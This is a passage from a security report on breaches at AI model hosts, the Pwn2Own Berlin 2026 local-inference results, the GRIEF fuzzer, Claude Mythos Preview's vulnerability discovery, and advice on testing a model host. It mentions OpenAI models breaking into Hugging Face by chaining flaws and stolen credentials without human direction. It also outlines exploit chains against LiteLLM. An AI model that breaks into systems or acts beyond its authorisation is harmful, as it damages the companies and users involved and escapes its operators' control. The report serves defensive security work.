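Early notices are often wrong about the extent of a breach. Fireworks initially had no evidence that the intruder had reached datasets or models, but later found that they had. On the evening of November 2, it told Notion about a small set of exposed data, which turned out to be artificial test data. On November 6, it warned that the intruder might have reached real customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed the final dataset. Notion contacted its customers the next day.

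The Notion case suggests that a host should warn customers before it is certain. A warning that seemed to involve no real customers led Notion to disconnect its systems from Fireworks by the morning of November 3 and delete all its data there on November 4. The warning could have been more useful if it had come sooner. It came nine days after the October 24 break-in and almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials.

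Deleting the data protected it from another theft but also made the investigation more dependent on Fireworks. Notion identified the leaked chats from a dataset that Fireworks provided four days after the deletion, so somebody had evidently kept a copy. A customer in this position should save a list of what it stored, and preferably an offline copy, before deleting anything.

A good notice tells people which of their secrets to replace. Cursor emailed administrators at affected customers a list of specific exposed keys, and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. For the altered extension, it published scripts that users could run to check their machines, and warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. Notion let affected customers retrieve the exposed chats from inside their workspace so they could judge what was sensitive.

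Hugging Face instead advised everyone to replace their tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly. General advice is quicker to send and reaches people the investigators might have missed, but many users will ignore it. A host can send a general warning in the first days and individual lists later.

Hugging Face had to correct its description of how long the incident lasted, because the whole campaign ran about two days longer than the activity inside its systems. Customers need the dates of the intrusion into the host to work out whether a token was at risk and which days of logs to search. If the start date is wrong, a customer could miss the first stolen file.

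### Suppliers and development machines

Development machines are hard to secure because engineers need to run unfinished code on them and try new tools without waiting for approval. The machines often hold real customer data, because artificial examples don't reveal every problem. A host can therefore protect its production servers and still lose customers' files from a machine that no customer connects to. Giving development its own accounts, network and artificial data would reduce the damage from a breach. Where engineers need real data, they can use a small sample that the system deletes after a set time.

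Cursor releases its application from a separate code system that the intruder never reached, so its official updates were safe. The marketplace cache had no such protection, even though the extensions in it also run on users' computers.

A host also depends on the security of suppliers' machines that it doesn't control. Fireworks depended on its cloud provider's security, and Fireworks' customers depended on both companies, perhaps without knowing which provider Fireworks used. The sandbox at Modal was a different risk because it belonged to a Modal customer unknown to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have reviewed that customer's security in advance, so it had to be ready for an attack from anywhere.

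David recommends that companies ask what an AI supplier holds and what else it can reach. They should also limit what each key they give a supplier can access and which networks it can be used from. Cursor has since expanded such network limits where it could. These limits stop a thief from using a copied key on an outside network, but they don't stop an intruder who is already working from the supplier's own machines.

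Suppose the insurance company wants an outside host to sort 5,000 old claims letters by type. It could remove names from the letters, scan them for passwords, and put them in a storage area that contains nothing else. It could then give the host a key that works only from the host's addresses and expires after a week. If someone broke into the host a month later, the key would no longer work. The letters might still be on the host's machines, so the insurer also has to have them deleted and check that they were.

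David also advises companies to practise cutting a supplier off quickly. Cursor and Notion both moved their work away from Fireworks, which was easier because other hosts can run the same open models. A customer whose private version of a model exists only on the host's servers can't leave so quickly. It should keep its own copy of the weights. It would also need that copy to check whether anyone had changed the weights in use.

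## Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 and automated testing: finding flaws before attackers do

A company has to look for unpublished flaws like those in Hugging Face's dataset loader, or pay someone else to, if it wants to find them before attackers do. The usual method is penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission and report how they got in and what they could reach.

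A vulnerability scanner only looks for software versions with published flaws. A company can run one every night, and it would have caught an unpatched LMDeploy server but not the faults in Hugging Face's loader. A scanner also lists flaws one by one, while a tester can combine them, as Obsidian Security did with three in LiteLLM.

Testers have limited time and agree beforehand which machines they may touch, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Companies need scans as well as tests, because scans cover more machines but examine each one less thoroughly.

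### Six break-ins on stage

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which researchers attack copies of well-known products for prize money. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, belongs to the security company Trend Micro and reports the flaws to the products' makers. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 31 targets in ten categories for the May 14–16 contest. One category, "local inference", covered Ollama, LiteLLM, LM Studio and llama.cpp, with a top prize of $40,000 for each.

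Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules, contestants attacked over the contest network from their own laptops and had to run code of their choice on the target. They had three attempts of ten minutes each. The targets ran in their default configurations, and a full prize required flaws that neither the maker nor the organiser already knew about. Later winners on the same target earned less. For one NVIDIA tool in another category, the organiser ruled out pickle flaws, presumably because they were too easy to find.

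The results come from the daily reports by Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and from Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026):

| Target | Team | Flaws used | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | k3vg3n | Three, combined | $40,000 |
| LiteLLM | Out Of Bounds | Several, one already used in the contest | $17,750 |
| LiteLLM | Ikotas Labs | Already known | $8,000 |
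| LM Studio | STAR Labs | Five, combined | $40,000 |
| LM Studio | OtterSec | Code injection | $20,000 |
| Ollama | Out Of Bounds | Two, one known but unpatched | $28,000 |

These prizes add up to $153,750, about 12% of the $1,298,250 that Childs gives for the whole contest, which produced 47 previously unknown flaws.

All six attempts in the category worked, but an ordinary attacker wouldn't have that success rate, because contestants prepare for weeks and rarely enter without a working attack. One team also withdrew its LM Studio entry. According to STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch*, the LiteLLM contestants started with an ordinary user's key, so their results show what an employee or a key thief could do, not a stranger. Nobody tried llama.cpp, which is weak evidence about its safety. Its RPC server, which had several critical flaws that autumn, is optional, so the contest's default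 configuration would probably have excluded it.

In three of the six break-ins, someone else already knew about at least one of the flaws. If different contestants keep finding the same flaws, attackers can presumably find them too.

The organisers also turned away researchers with working attacks, for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) quotes Childs as saying that AI tools had caused the rush of entries, close to 100 of which arrived in the last 72 hours of registration. One rejected group had reportedly found 86 flaws in PyTorch, Ollama, LiteLLM and other software, but that figure comes from community tracking that Security Point Break did not verify.

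### Four attacks on a moving target

STAR Labs, a Singapore security company, also prepared an attack on LiteLLM but did not get a contest slot for it. Its researchers had to start again several times because LiteLLM's developers kept fixing the flaws the attack relied on. From version 1.83.7 on, new stable builds came out four to nine days apart.

| Stable build | Released | Attacker starts with | What stopped the attack |
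|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3 | March 17 | No key | A patch, another team's publication and a contest rule |
| 1.83.7 | April 19 | Ordinary user's key | A patch to the function for editing user accounts |
| 1.83.10 | April 28 | Ordinary user's key | A new check on invitations |
| 1.83.14 | May 2 | Ordinary user's key | A patch to how the gateway stores settings |
| 1.83.14, patch 3 | May 8 | Ordinary user's key | Nothing before the contest |

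While reading LiteLLM's fix for an earlier flaw, the researchers found a way around one of its permission checks and used it in their attack on version 1.83.7. The developers then blocked a later step of that attack but did not fix the bypass, so the researchers used it again on 1.83.10. A company that retested only the reported attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

The flaw in LiteLLM 1.83.14 was nearly the same as one the developers had fixed about two weeks earlier. They had stopped users from putting references to the gateway's secrets in live requests, but hadn't applied the same rule to settings that the gateway saves and reads later. STAR Labs traces this to LiteLLM's design, in which many parts of the program looked up secrets separately. After finding a flaw like this, testers should check every other place where the program does the same thing.

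The developers fixed the stored-settings flaw before the contest, but the contest build did not include the fix. After the contest, STAR Labs adapted its attack to that build and demonstrated it on its own copy. An operator who had read about the fix and saw a recent build number could easily have thought the server was safe, so testers need to examine the exact build that the company runs.

From version 1.83.7 on, the last step of every attack used a feature the developers had deliberately kept, which lets administrators start programs as MCP tools. Each patch therefore blocked one way of becoming an administrator, and the researchers looked for another. For companies that don't need local tools, running the gateway without the ability to start programs would have been a more lasting defence.

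The account-editing flaw also appears to be the one that Obsidian Security reported in February as part of its own chain. STAR Labs found it in April, before the fix reached a stable build.

STAR Labs' researchers used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to search LiteLLM's code, and it found one useful flaw within minutes. They concluded that people still had to work out how to combine flaws into a full attack. Early users of newer models reached a similar conclusion that month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But in July, OpenAI's models combined flaws and stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face without a person directing them.

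### Fuzzing an inference server

Fuzzing is an older way to automate the search. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, so they miss faults that appear only when several users' requests overlap. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues described GRIEF, a fuzzer that varies whole sequences of requests to an inference server.

Each test is a timed list of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and splices lists together. It monitors delays and the KV cache to select which lists to develop further. For example, it can follow a list that fills the cache with one that immediately puts the server under heavy load.

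Rounding differences can decide between two nearly tied tokens, so a strange answer doesn't prove a fault. GRIEF replays a suspicious test under controlled conditions, finds the first token that differs, and compares the log probabilities of the two tokens in the replay. If the original token was among the few most likely tokens and the gap is smaller than a set tolerance ε, GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless; otherwise it reports a fault.

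The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model, and found 15 potential flaws. Developers confirmed ten, and two had CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown covers only 13 of the 15. Seven corrupt shared data or break the separation between users, four slow other users down, and two crash the server.

The data corruption is the most worrying because the output looks normal. In one test, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15. When the request ran alone, the model answered 87 in all ten trials. When an attacker's request ran at the same time, it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten, in fluent and confident prose. The attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer would be, though. Three unrelated attack prompts produced the same corrupted text.

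In a test of slowdowns on vLLM, one attacker sent valid requests one at a time while eight other clients used the server. Before the attack, these clients completed 3,618 requests and typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token. During 47 minutes of attack, only 16 of their requests got a first token. The server reported no error and recovered as soon as the attacker stopped.

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The crash occurred only after 53 events in a particular order, and the server's log looked normal until just before it, so the recorded sequence was essential for finding the cause.

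GRIEF sends only valid requests through the public interface, so it wouldn't find an open management port, a malicious model file or a pickle flaw on an internal connection. It treats near-ties cautiously, so it could also miss real corruption that makes only a small difference. It needs extra code for each new inference server, and the researchers haven't shown how it performs on multi-machine clusters. It would still be worth running overnight on a spare server with one GPU before each upgrade.

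### AI systems that look for flaws

Language models can search for a much wider range of flaws because they can read code. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could secure their own software. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security companies, checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious. They judged 91% of these to be real and 62% to be serious.

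Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13). The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious published flaws at 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on finding them had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

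Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the finding on exploitation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. As the journalist Quinn noted, the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In a real attack since then, the Hugging Face break-in, different models got deep into a company with working detection before the company shut them out.

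Later figures show that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. By November 2, Anthropic had listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the full list with the 217 flaws marked as fixed and calls the result a staggering failure. The comparison is unfair, because most candidates were still waiting for review and Anthropic hadn't reported them to anyone.

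A better comparison counts only the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. In May, 97 of the 1,596 had patches, according to Anthropic's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). By the end of November, 629 of 5,087 had patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to almost 4,500.

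VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, also raises fairer objections. It found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, which suggests accuracy is much lower on code that others have already searched thoroughly. It also found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws it attributes to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that attackers have not tried them yet.

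In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take the data on trust. They still do for more than 30,000 candidate flaws without a public entry. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could let independent reviewers examine a random sample.

### Who gains from faster discovery

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. After finding one, an attacker has to write an attack, while a defender has to report the flaw, write a patch and get every operator to install it. Those defensive steps depend on people who are already overloaded, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

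In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks on average to patch. That average can cover only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 reported by then were still open. Adding Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix gives about eight weeks from report to installation, even for a flaw that the maintainers patch promptly. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different software, but attackers have exploited flaws in AI servers within a day of publication.

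Companies that write, run and update their own services can patch the flaws that AI finds much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while the open-source projects had patched 75 serious ones. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

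For now, faster discovery of flaws probably favours attackers on software that volunteers maintain and thousands of companies install themselves, such as vLLM, SGLang and LiteLLM. This could change if AI also writes and tests most patches and operators install them automatically. Searching new code before release would help most, because flaws fixed at that stage don't require operators to install a patch.

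From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and others after 45 days (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It is shortening the deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The overlapping entries at Pwn2Own support that argument. But SGLang's maintainers left reports unanswered for months, and in such cases a shorter deadline would mean that flaws become public sooner, while operators still have no patch.

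### Testing a model host

Suppose the insurance company hires testers for its chat assistant. If they start only from the internet, they may spend the whole time failing to get past the login, and the company will learn nothing about what an intruder could do after getting in. The testers should also start with an ordinary employee's key and, separately, with command-line access to the inference server.

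Testers use an employee's key to try every management interface, including those of add-ons such as a cache server. They check whether an ordinary user can change a role, a model's address or a filter, and whether the inference server will accept new weights. They also try published example keys.

Testers look for routes from the inference server to the stored weights. The server has to read its own model, but it shouldn't be able to change the master copy or open other models' files. The testers also check whether they can get cloud credentials that give direct access to the storage. They can prove access with a harmless marker file, without taking the real weights.

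To test egress limits, testers try to send out ten gigabytes of random data, which takes eight seconds at 10 Gbit/s and 22 hours at 1 Mbit/s. They repeat the attempt from both the server and the storage, through ordinary web traffic, DNS lookups and any site on the approved list. The company records how much data got out before something blocked it.

Only a few managers should know the dates of the test, because it also measures whether the defenders notice. Afterwards, the testers compare each step in their log with the company's alerts. If they added a login key on Monday and the first alert came on Thursday, a real intruder would have had three days of undetected access. The company can also ask its staff to remove the testers' access and check whether they find all of it.

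Some tests should be run on a copy of the system, because GRIEF's request sequences could stop the service for real customers and testers have no need to read claimants' letters. An AI agent that runs the tests needs firm limits on where it can connect, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

After the company fixes the flaws the testers found, the testers should retry their attacks on the build the company actually runs and look for other ways to reach the same result.
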